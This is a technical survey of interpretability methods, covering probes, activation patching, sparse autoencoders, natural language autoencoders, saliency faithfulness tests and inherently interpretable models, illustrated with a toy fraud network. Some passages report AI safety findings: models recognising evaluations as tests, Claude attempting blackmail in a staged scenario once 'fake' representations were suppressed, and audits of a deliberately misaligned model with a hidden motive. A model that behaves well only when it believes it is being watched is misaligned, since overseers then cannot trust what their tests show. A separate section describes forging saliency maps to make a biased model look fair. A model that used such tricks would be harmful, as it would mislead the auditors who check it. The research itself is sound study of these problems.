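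The examples define the concept, so a careless collection gives a misleading answer. If all the striped pictures are also high in contrast, the vector may represent contrast. The score counts only the sign of each slope, so a tiny positive effect on every zebra picture gets a score of 1, the same as a large one.

Step 3 on its own is a probe, a small classifier trained on internal activity. Probes take little compute and are widely used. In one simple kind, researchers average a model's activations over many texts about cats and treat the result as the "cat direction". Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that Anthropic built a probe for signs that Claude Mythos Preview was representing its situation as a test, and that it found them in 8% to 17% of cases.

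But a successful probe shows only that the information can be decoded, not that the model uses it, as Madsen and colleagues note in their work on interpretable language models. We can see the difference by adding a second hidden unit, g = max(0, x1 − x2), to the fraud network and connecting it to the output with a weight of zero.

| Transaction | h | g | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
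| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On these four transactions, a probe that reads g can identify "new device, correct address" without error, even though the score doesn't depend on g.

### Activation patching and circuits

Researchers test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing that information inside the model and observing the output. In activation patching, they run the model on one input, save some of its internal activations, and insert them into a run on another input.

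For the transaction (1, 1), the hidden unit h is 0. Replacing it with 1, its value for (0, 0), drops the score from 1 to 0. Replacing g with 1, its value for (1, 0), leaves the score at 1. These two patches show that the network uses h but not g.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation. Even an unused unit may rise and fall with the output, because both depend on the same input. A patch changes the unit while the input stays fixed, so any change in the output must have come through the unit.

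Causal tracing, which interferes with components inside a network, uses three runs: one normal, one corrupted, and one corrupted with a single internal state restored. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) gave a language model a sentence about the location of the Space Needle. They scrambled the landmark's name until the model no longer answered "Seattle", then restored one internal state at a time. Restoring states in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, did the most to recover the answer.

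More recent interventions replace one recognisable concept with another. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* describes how Anthropic swapped Claude's internal representation of "spider" for that of "ant" while the model was working out how many legs the animal has, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency, so several later computations evidently draw on the same representation.

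A *circuit* is a set of components that together carry out a task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found 26 attention heads, the units that move information between words, and sorted them into seven groups. One group detects that "John" occurs twice, and another copies the other name, "Mary", to the output. When the researchers disabled the heads that copy the name, other heads took over much of the copying.

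Those backup heads show a limit of patching. A component can matter in normal operation and still seem unimportant when researchers remove it, just as removing one fraud sign from (1, 1) has no effect. A patch may also create a combination of internal values that no real input produces. Circuits also take a lot of work for a narrow result. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) accept that interventions give more faithful local explanations, but find these explanations hard to combine into an account of the whole model.

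### Why this work counts as post-hoc

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network into steps that people can follow. Gao and colleagues group it with LIME, even though it studies the model's real parts, because both apply external tools to a model after training. They call a method intrinsic only if its interpretable components lie on the path of the computation, so that changing one directly changes the output.

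A probe fails that test because the company could delete it without affecting any score. The hidden unit h is harder to classify. It lies on the path, and changing it changes the output, but training gave it no meaning that people could rely on. Someone who inspected the network later labeled it "neither warning sign is present", and that label could be wrong even though the unit is real. In a concept bottleneck model, by contrast, the developers assign named concepts to the units during training.

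### Sparse autoencoders

Labelling units one at a time works poorly when concepts are spread across them. In Astral Codex Ten's illustration, neurons 1 and 2 together represent "cat", 1 and 3 represent "chair", and 2 and 3 represent "bread", so neuron 1 alone could indicate either "cat" or "chair". If each concept adds 1 to both of its neurons, "cat" (1, 1, 0) and "chair" (1, 0, 1) together produce the activations (2, 1, 1), but someone has to know the three patterns to recover the concepts from those values.

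A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for such patterns. It rebuilds an activation vector a from a large dictionary of directions dₖ, using as few of them as possible, by minimising

‖a − Σ sₖ · dₖ‖² + λ · Σ |sₖ|

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises the strengths sₖ, so most of them end up at zero. Afterwards, a person or a language model labels each direction, usually called a feature or latent, based on the texts that activate it most.

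OpenAI used an SAE to study a model that sometimes gave misaligned answers, which conflicted with what its developers intended. Researchers collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompts and selected the 100 latents whose attribution differed most within the pairs. Words closely associated with the top latents included "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent". OpenAI tested separately whether the latents affected the model's behaviour, because a latent can differ between two sets of answers without causing the difference.

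Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) notes that even a short transcript can contain thousands to millions of SAE feature activations, many of which concern syntax or particular words. An experimental version of the SAE first averages the activations over a whole turn of conversation. In one example, a model was asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it and answered 95 instead of 88. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the averaged version concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model that judged both sets preferred the averaged features as a description in 77% of cases. However, it picked out the right turn from ten only 74% of the time using the averaged features, compared with 95% using the ordinary ones.

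The labels may oversimplify what features respond to. Astral Codex Ten reports that a feature labelled "God" might also activate on vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection. It also reports that SAE-based tools generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection.

Some researchers have gone back to studying single neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons in open models by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to steer behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. Shone and Dunlap also used them to study "unlearning", which is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model,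 and concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead.

### Whether the explanations are unique

A researcher who finds a convincing circuit would like to say that it is how the model works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's standards guarantee that only one explanation will pass. They trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. More than one passed in every case. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed tests of causal alignment, which check whether interventions on the network have the effects that an algorithm predicts. A single algorithm could align with different parts of the same network.

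In the fraud network, for example, h could be read as computing "no warning sign", which the output then reverses. It could also be read as computing "some warning sign", with 0 standing for yes, and the output passes that answer on. Under both readings, setting h to 1 makes the score 0, so patching h cannot distinguish them. Interventions can rule out a wrong explanation, such as one that gives g a role, but more than one explanation may remain.

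It is uncertain how far the result extends to large models. They contain far more possible circuits, but an explanation of a large model must also match more behaviour. An engineer who wants to change the score would act the same way under either reading of h, but having two readings is a problem for anyone who claims to have found *the* algorithm.

SAEs with partly random weights can perform nearly as well as fully trained ones. An SAE has an encoder, which sets the strength of each feature, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), by Korznikov and colleagues, compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which one of these halves was frozen at random values. The researchers replaced a language model's activations with each SAE's reconstruction and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. The frozen versions did only modestly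 worse. Another version, which allowed small adjustments to random decoder directions, closely matched fully trained SAEs of a standard type and sometimes beat them. When the researchers trained probes on the five most useful features, the frozen versions trailed fully trained SAEs by only 3% to 8%.

If nearly random directions score almost as well as trained ones, a good score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the units in which the model computes. These results do not prove that trained features are meaningless, because a large random dictionary may contain directions close to many real concepts, and the half of the SAE that is still trained can learn to use them. Evidence for a particular feature has to come from interventions on that feature.

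### Translating internal activity into text

SAE features come from a fixed dictionary and need labels. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the dictionary with ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds one from two modified copies of the language model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation vector into a short text. The second, the reconstructor, turns the text back into a vector. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstructed vector close to the original.

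Unmodified copies produce nonsense, so the researchers first train them on summaries of the text that came before each activation. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Training on the summaries alone gives 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The NLA's text at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit" before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the text, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. When they scaled up the difference enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes.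 The method worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines, but it shows that the text reflected something the model was using.

NLAs have also been useful in practice. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The NLA texts repeatedly suggested that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes a test in which automated auditors had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. Without access to the model's training data, they succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% with other tools.

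However, the training reward doesn't require the text to be true. An NLA's text could identify an activation without describing it, as a barcode does for a product. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early result from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar system. That system's texts identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying what those activations contained.

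Another objection is that a verbaliser may just guess the text the model was reading and paraphrase it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers evidence against this. The researchers gave the same conversation to three versions of a model, each trained to conceal a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). The NLA's texts named each version's secret word at 14% to 27% of positions, which paraphrasing the conversation could not achieve. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also found information that ordinary questioning missed. In one test, using English essays by speakers of nine other languages, the small open model Qwen3-8B usually identified hidden attributes such as the writer's native language better from NLA texts about its own activations than from the essays.

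Still, individual claims are often false. The NLA text for the couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Readers can catch such an invention by checking the prompt, but they have no similar check for a claim about the model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and confirm them with other methods. The computation required is also an obstacle, since an NLA generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes.

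The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic used in the spider experiment, gives single words instead of sentences. It averages the slopes that link activity at a middle layer to later activity. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for October 2026 describes an improved version that mostly discards contexts where those slopes are noisy. According to The Decoder, the lens produced words such as "fake" and "fictional" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a staged blackmail scenario. When researchers suppressed those representations, the model attempted blackmail in some runs. Suppressing them showed that the model's good behaviour in the test had depended partly on representing the scenario as fake, which a probe alone could not have established.

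Laboratories have changed their aims in response to these mixed results. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Such translation is also more urgently needed, because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the written output may miss more. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on these tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

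## Whether input scores describe the model faithfully

The scores for the transaction (1, 1) ranged from 0 to 1, and each was the correct result of its own formula, but a correct score can still mislead. Correcting the wrong address would leave the fraud score at 1. If the payment company tells a customer that the address "contributed 0.5", though, the customer will probably expect the correction to lower the fraud score by about that much.

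### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues, whose company Guide Labs builds interpretable language models, turn this expectation into a definition. They call scores faithful with respect to a particular family of changes, such as removing words, if two conditions hold. *Agreement* means that the scores predict what each change does to the output, within a stated tolerance ξ:

|actual change − change implied by the scores| ≤ ξ

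*Validity* means that training prepared the model for changes of that kind.

The fraud model shows why the family of changes has to be part of the definition.

| Score for each sign | Predicted fall if one sign goes | Actual fall | Predicted fall if both go | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion: 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| LIME, presence weighted 4 to 1: 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Shapley value or Integrated Gradients: 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

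Occlusion gives the exact effect of removing either sign alone, while Shapley values add up to the exact effect of removing both. No pair of scores can do both, because the first requires two zeros and the second requires a sum of 1. The best compromise is to score each sign 1/3, which is off by 1/3 whether one sign is removed or both.

Removing one sign is a valid change if the company's records include transactions with only one sign, but not if every past transaction had both signs or neither.

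Madsen and colleagues argue that gradient methods tend to fail agreement, because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and people usually care about large ones. They also object that input-removal methods often substitute values unfamiliar to the model, which amounts to a failure of validity. They accept that either kind of method can succeed on a given model, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee it.

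Validity is a strict condition, and it suits Guide Labs, which hides words while training its own models. A company worried about strange transactions may want to know exactly what its model does with them. Agreement is harder to dispute, yet most tests researchers have run on saliency maps check something weaker.

### Randomising the network

A map that describes a network should change when the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one, they replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output, and redrew the map after each step. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

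Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed, no matter how many layers were randomized. With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a junco (a small bird) in a photograph stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomized. But the signs of the scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, which anyone looking only at brightness would have missed.

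Adebayo and colleagues trace the surviving outline to the multiplication by pixel values, which leaves the photograph visible even when the slopes are noise. Guided backpropagation maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained model. A one-layer network helps explain the likeness, because the slope at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and that pattern changes wherever the image has an edge.

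A method that fails these checks is a poor tool for debugging, since its map would look the same for a broken network. Passing is much weaker evidence about a method than failing, because a method that filled the map with random numbers calculated from the weights would also pass.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also questions the failures, reporting that the results depend on the images. The researchers made pictures containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained networks to label only one of them. The maps then highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from a random network's maps. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed, so this version of the check gives no reason to prefer one over the other. In an ordinary photograph with one central object, maps from trained and random networks may highlight the same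 thing because there is little else to highlight. This objection weakens the case against guided backpropagation but doesn't eliminate it, because the method's scores for the fraud model still depend on how the network is built.

### Deleting pixels, with and without retraining

Another way to test a map is to remove or add pixels in the order it ranks them and measure the model's confidence. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko popularised two curves for this. A *deletion* curve shows the model's confidence as pixels are removed, starting with the highest-ranked. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly. An *insertion* curve shows confidence as pixels are added to an empty image in the same order, so it should rise quickly. Researchers usually summarise each curve by the area under it.

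The curves depend on the order of the input scores but not their size. For the fraud transaction, removing either sign leaves the model's output at 1, and removing the other as well drops it to 0, so input scores of 0.9 and 0.1 do exactly as well as 0.5 and 0.5.

Deleting pixels also produces images unlike any in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the drop must have come from the images being unfamiliar rather than from lost information.

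Their remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90% of them, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images, and repeat this five times.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of a network trained after random deletion. A good ranking should do more damage.

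Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of saliency methods on three collections of photographs. Deleting the inputs scored highest by plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation did less damage than random deletion, at every level of deletion. Ordinary SmoothGrad was also worse than random. Two related methods did far better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

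The basic methods slightly beat random deletion once the researchers squared their scores. Squaring cannot reorder scores that are all positive, so the improvement presumably came from pixels with large negative scores, which had originally ranked as the least important.

A deeper objection is that retraining produces a different network from the one the map describes. For the variant of the fraud model that uses only the new-device sign, a correct explanation gives all the credit to that sign. But if the two signs always occur together in the company's records, deleting the device sign and retraining will produce a model that uses the address and is just as accurate. The correct explanation will then appear to have failed. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until all the redundant features are gone, so they recommend deleting features at several levels. That would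 still not show which of the two signs the original model used.

ROAR also favours blurry maps, according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), which found the same bias in a later alternative called ROAD. This fits an earlier experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), where smoothing the maps from the paper's own method raised its ROAR result to about the level of Grad-CAM's. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so deleting scattered pixels leaves much of their information in the pixels around them, while following a smooth map deletes whole patches. Hooker and colleagues themselves noticed that their two best methods seemed to remove entire objects. Blur cannot be the whole explanation, though, because random deletion scatters the deleted pixels most and still lowered accuracy more than the basic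 methods did. The pattern of deleted pixels may also help a retrained network, for example when grey dots trace the outline of a bird.

### The breast MRI study of 2026

Choosing what to put in place of deleted pixels remained a problem after ROAR. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen tested seven saliency methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They hid patches in four ways: by filling them with a very dark value, a very bright value or the darkest value in the scan, and by *attention masking*, which leaves the patch out of the transformer's calculations. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for three of the methods and for random deletion, where lower is better.

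| Method | Very dark | Darkest in scan | Very bright | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

The best method beats a random order by only 0.009 with very dark patches, but by 0.176 with attention masking. A hospital that ran only the first test might conclude that all saliency maps are worthless, or that any of them is good enough. HiResCAM, a modification of Grad-CAM intended to be more faithful, scored worse than Grad-CAM in all four columns.

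Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the ranking of methods changes with the replacement. The evidence is weaker at the top of the table, where Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swap places by margins within the confidence intervals.

Grad-CAM succeeded partly because it draws its map for a particular class. When the researchers averaged its maps over all three classes, its area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which is close to random. Comparing such a method with one that cannot distinguish classes is therefore unfair unless the comparison accounts for this difference.

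A map's appearance was a poor guide to how well its method did in the tests. In a malignant case, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, and Grad-CAM's map was the most diffuse of them, yet Grad-CAM did best overall in the deletion and insertion tests. The study covers one task and a classifier that was right only 57% of the time, so the ranking may not carry over to stronger models. By the standard of Madsen and colleagues, attention masking is valid only if the classifier learned to cope with missing patches during training.

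### Explanations built to mislead

The failures described so far are accidental, but Sarpong and Commey note that an attacker can also produce almost any saliency map while hardly changing the prediction. Some attacks alter the input too slightly to notice, and others alter the model.

Suppose a developer adds a third feature to the fraud model, x3, which is 1 if the customer gets the company's newsletter and 0 otherwise, along with the term

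0.001 · sin(2000π · x3)

This term is 0 for every real customer, so adding it changes no predictions. But its slope at x3 = 1 is not 0, so the gradient map for a newsletter subscriber with both warning signs now gives 0 to the signs and about 6.3 to the newsletter. Integrated Gradients would give the newsletter 0 if computed exactly, because the term's rises and falls cancel along the path.

Methods that remove inputs have a different weakness. A model can be built to use another rule on altered records. Suppose each transaction stores ten details twice, such as the billing country, and the two copies always match in real records. A dishonest company could score customers by nationality when all ten pairs match and by the warning signs otherwise. LIME switches fields off at random, so any one pair matches half the time and all ten match in only one altered record out of 1,024. Its linear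 fit would therefore describe almost only the rule based on the warning signs. Removing the nationality field alone would expose this trick, because all the pairs would still match.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that LIME and SHAP are vulnerable to "fair washing", in which an explanation makes a biased model look fair. An auditor who receives only scores from the company under audit has little protection against this.

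### The disagreement problem

Krishna and colleagues mainly studied disagreement that arises without an attacker. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists were concerned when methods disagreed about which features ranked highest, in what order, or in which direction a feature pushed the prediction. They did not mind differences in the scores themselves, since 24 of them regarded scores from different methods as not comparable.

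The researchers turned these complaints into six measures and applied them to six methods. *Feature agreement*, for example, is the fraction of the top k features that two explanations share. *Rank agreement* counts only the shared features that hold the same position in both lists.

They trained one network on data about defendants scored by COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants. Feature agreement was bound to look better because the data set has only seven features and the researchers compared the top five, so any two lists must share at least three. The lowest possible result is 0.6, and lists drawn at random would average 0.71.

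Disagreement was worse for news articles, where most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. For images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored large patches, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

Much of this disagreement has a known cause. On the tabular datasets, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The first pair measures sensitivity, while the second also multiplies by the input, the same split that Han and colleagues found in linear models. Users mostly treated the results as competing answers to one question, even though the methods measure different things. In a follow-up study, they usually chose between the results by an arbitrary rule or did not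 know how to choose.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes adding agreement between explanation methods to the training objective, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree about the finished model. This might spare users some confusion, but agreement between methods is weak evidence of faithfulness. For example, at (1, 1), plain gradients, gradient times input and occlusion all assign 0 to both fraud signs, although the two signs together account for the entire score.

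### Right about the model, misleading about the data

Retraining a model can change its explanation even when the explanation method stays the same. *Signal or noise* describes networks that classify heartbeat recordings, trained on the same data from different random starting points. All were accurate, but the correlation between their attribution maps averaged only 0.52. The study cites the principle that models computing the same function should get the same scores, but equally accurate networks may compute different functions. For example, the device-only fraud model and its address-only surrogate agree on every past transaction, yet correct explanations of the two share no features.

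The maps may therefore be faithful to each network and still be useless to a cardiologist who wants to know which part of a heartbeat matters. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a general result of this kind. When features are collinear, meaning that a straight-line formula gives one from another, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. ("Complete" here describes a ranking, not scores that add up.) The order of a collinear pair is effectively a coin flip. The paper's solution is to average SHAP scores over many models, but the averages don't describe any single model.

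Methods can also give scores to features that have no statistical connection with the outcome, as *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out. Suppose a model predicts the weight of a parcel's contents by subtracting the weight of the box from the reading on the scale. If heavy boxes are no more likely than light ones to have heavy contents, the weight of the box on its own doesn't help predict the weight of the contents. Most popular methods still give it a nonzero score. That score is faithful, because the model does use the box's weight, but it isn't evidence that the box's weight is related to the weight of the contents.

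### What the impossibility theorem states

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; journal version 2024), Bilodeau and colleagues asked what anyone can infer from scores alone. Their main theorem concerns methods that satisfy completeness and *linearity*, the Shapley condition about sums of functions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both.

Suppose someone looks at the scores for one prediction and has to decide whether a claim about the model's behaviour near that input is true, such as "raising this feature raises the output". Let *sensitivity* be the probability of accepting the claim when it is true, and *specificity* the probability of rejecting it when it is false, each for the least favourable model. Then, whatever rule the person uses to read the scores,

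sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Someone who ignored the scores and accepted the claim at random with probability p would accept a true claim with probability p and reject a false one with probability 1 − p, and these add up to 1. No way of interpreting the scores is guaranteed to achieve a higher total.

The theorem applies only if the class of models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input can stay fixed while its behaviour elsewhere changes. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood the claim is about.

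We can see the problem by comparing the fraud model, f = min(1, x1 + x2), with a simple average, g = (x1 + x2)/2.

| At (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0) | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each sign | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients score of each sign | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output after removing either sign | 1 | 0.5 |

A customer asks whether correcting the address would lower the score. It would under g but not under f, yet the input scores are 0.5 and 0.5 for both. Someone who sees only these input scores and answers "yes" with probability p is right about g with probability p and right about f with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, as in the theorem.

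In a model with one feature, completeness alone fixes the score at f(1) − f(0) for the input 1 and baseline 0. The functions x and min(3x, 2 − x) therefore both get a score of 1, even though the first is rising near x = 1 and the second is falling. The score depends only on the function's values at two distant points, so it can't show whether the function is rising or falling at either one.

The theorem shows that satisfying a small set of reasonable requirements, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do, doesn't help an attribution method answer questions about local behaviour. Sarpong and Commey's summary, that no attribution method can satisfy these requirements, is not quite right.

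*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that the result is unsurprising, because nobody should expect a linear summary to capture a highly nonlinear model. It presents its own impossibility results for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. The fraud example supports the worry about simple functions, since f has only two inputs and one kink, but it also suggests that the problem in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem can arise without much complexity. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes scoring groups of features instead. In the fraud model, a score of 1 for the two signs as a group correctly predicts what happens when both disappear, but it doesn't answer the customer's question about the address.

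### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem describes the worst case, so it does not show that SHAP misleads people about most models. If the company knew that its model was linear, as g is, the scores would answer the customer's question exactly. The theorem also does not cover methods that are not complete. A nonzero gradient, for example, correctly gives the direction in which the output moves if the change in the input is small enough.

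People can also test the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly, which they found can outperform many attribution methods that are more elaborate. One run answers the customer's question, because the score is still 1 when the input is (1, 0). Broader questions take more runs, such as estimating the share of blocked payments that a corrected address would release. The company could correct the address in a random sample of blocked payments and rerun the model on them. By a standard statistical bound, about 18,400 payments are enough to estimate the share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however many features the model has.

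Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built this kind of testing into FAX, a system in which a language model explains another model's decisions. FAX drafts an explanation and splits it into claims. One claim might be that a game-playing agent made a stone pickaxe to get iron. To test this, FAX can remove the iron from the game and run the agent again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, FAX drops or rewrites the claim.

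Kim and colleagues measured faithfulness by having a language model use each explanation to make five predictions about what the agent would do in altered situations, then running the agent to check them. Over 41 scenarios, 46% of the predictions from FAX's explanations were correct, compared with 20% for the best earlier approach. The figure was 18% when the language model reflected on its draft without running the agent, so the gain came from testing drafts by running the agent.

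The 46% figure is not the share of true statements in an explanation. An explanation that makes a few simple claims may get easier tests. Someone must also think of a claim before it can be tested directly. In FAX, SHAP scores help suggest claims, but only running the agent can confirm one.

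## Models designed to be interpretable

People can build a model that contains its own explanation, rather than test explanations of a black box one claim at a time. Before training, the designers decide which parts of the computation people should be able to read, and they restrict the model so that training produces those parts. The readable part is the whole model in a short scorecard, but it can be a single layer near the output in a language model.

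### Three levels of transparency

Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes three levels of transparency. Under the first, which is strict, a model is *simulatable* if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The fraud network is simulatable, even though nobody designed it to be interpretable, because anyone can add two numbers and cap the total at 1.

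A balanced decision tree with 1,024 leaves needs only ten questions to reach a prediction, but nobody can keep the whole tree in mind. Lipton therefore allows for two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction. The type of model does little to determine whether it is simulatable in either sense. A linear formula with thousands of variables can be harder to follow than a small neural network.

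A model is *decomposable* if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A formula with three anonymous inputs is not decomposable, however short it is. Even a weight with an obvious meaning has to be interpreted carefully. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

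*Algorithmic transparency* is about training. For a linear model, training provably converges on a single solution, but modern deep networks have no such guarantee. Lipton adds that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency.

### Conditions that a large model could meet

No model that writes fluent text is simulatable, so definitions for language models ask for less. Gao and colleagues, as noted earlier, require only that the interpretable components lie on the path of the computation. Madsen and colleagues make a similar demand, which they call *nativeness*, and combine it with agreement and validity, their two conditions for faithful scores. They then add two conditions about meaning:

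- *Interpretation:* the description that people read accurately says what each part of the model encodes.
- *Coverage:* the described parts account for at least a stated fraction of the prediction, and the explanation reports the remainder.

A model can satisfy the causal conditions and still fail on interpretation. For example, a unit labelled "sports" may also carry information about gender. Turning the unit down changes the output by exactly the predicted amount, but anyone who trusts the label will misunderstand why. Researchers call this concept leakage.

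The definition applies to a training procedure as well as to a finished model. In the fraud network, the hidden unit h lies on the path, and setting it to 1 has the expected effect. But another training run might produce the version with two hidden units, which gives the same scores without h. A designer has to make sure that every training run produces the readable parts.

Madsen and colleagues also say that a model is inherently interpretable only with respect to particular questions, such as which concepts contributed to a word. They do not claim that people can understand every component of the model.

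### Decision trees

The two-question tree from earlier, which checks the device and then the address, was a surrogate because the network still made the decisions. If the company used the tree to make the decisions instead, it would be an inherently interpretable model, and its disagreement with the network at (0.4, 0.4) would no longer be an error in an explanation.

Small decision trees are easy to read, but finding the best tree is an NP-complete problem, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Most software since the 1980s has therefore built trees greedily. It picks the question that looks best for the top of the tree, does the same in each branch, and never goes back to replace a bad question.

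A greedy algorithm can miss a simple rule. Suppose the company wants to flag transactions with exactly one of two warning signs, and all four combinations of signs are equally common. Splitting on either sign leaves both branches half flagged, so neither split seems to help and the algorithm may stop, even though splitting on both signs in turn would separate the cases perfectly.

Newer methods search for the tree that minimises

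(1/n) · Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C · (number of leaves)

Rudin and colleagues compare two methods of building a decision tree on a standard test problem called Monk 2. CART, a greedy method, produced 16 leaves and was right on 69.4% of new cases. GOSDT, which optimises the earlier training formula with the number of leaves as the penalty, needed 9 leaves and was right on 73.2%. From the CART result alone, someone might have blamed the poor accuracy on using a tree at all.

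The search is slow, and its running time often grows exponentially with the number of variables. As of 2021, the best methods could handle thousands of examples and tens of yes-or-no variables in about ten minutes. Continuous variables such as age slow the search further, because every possible cut-off becomes another yes-or-no variable.

### Scoring systems

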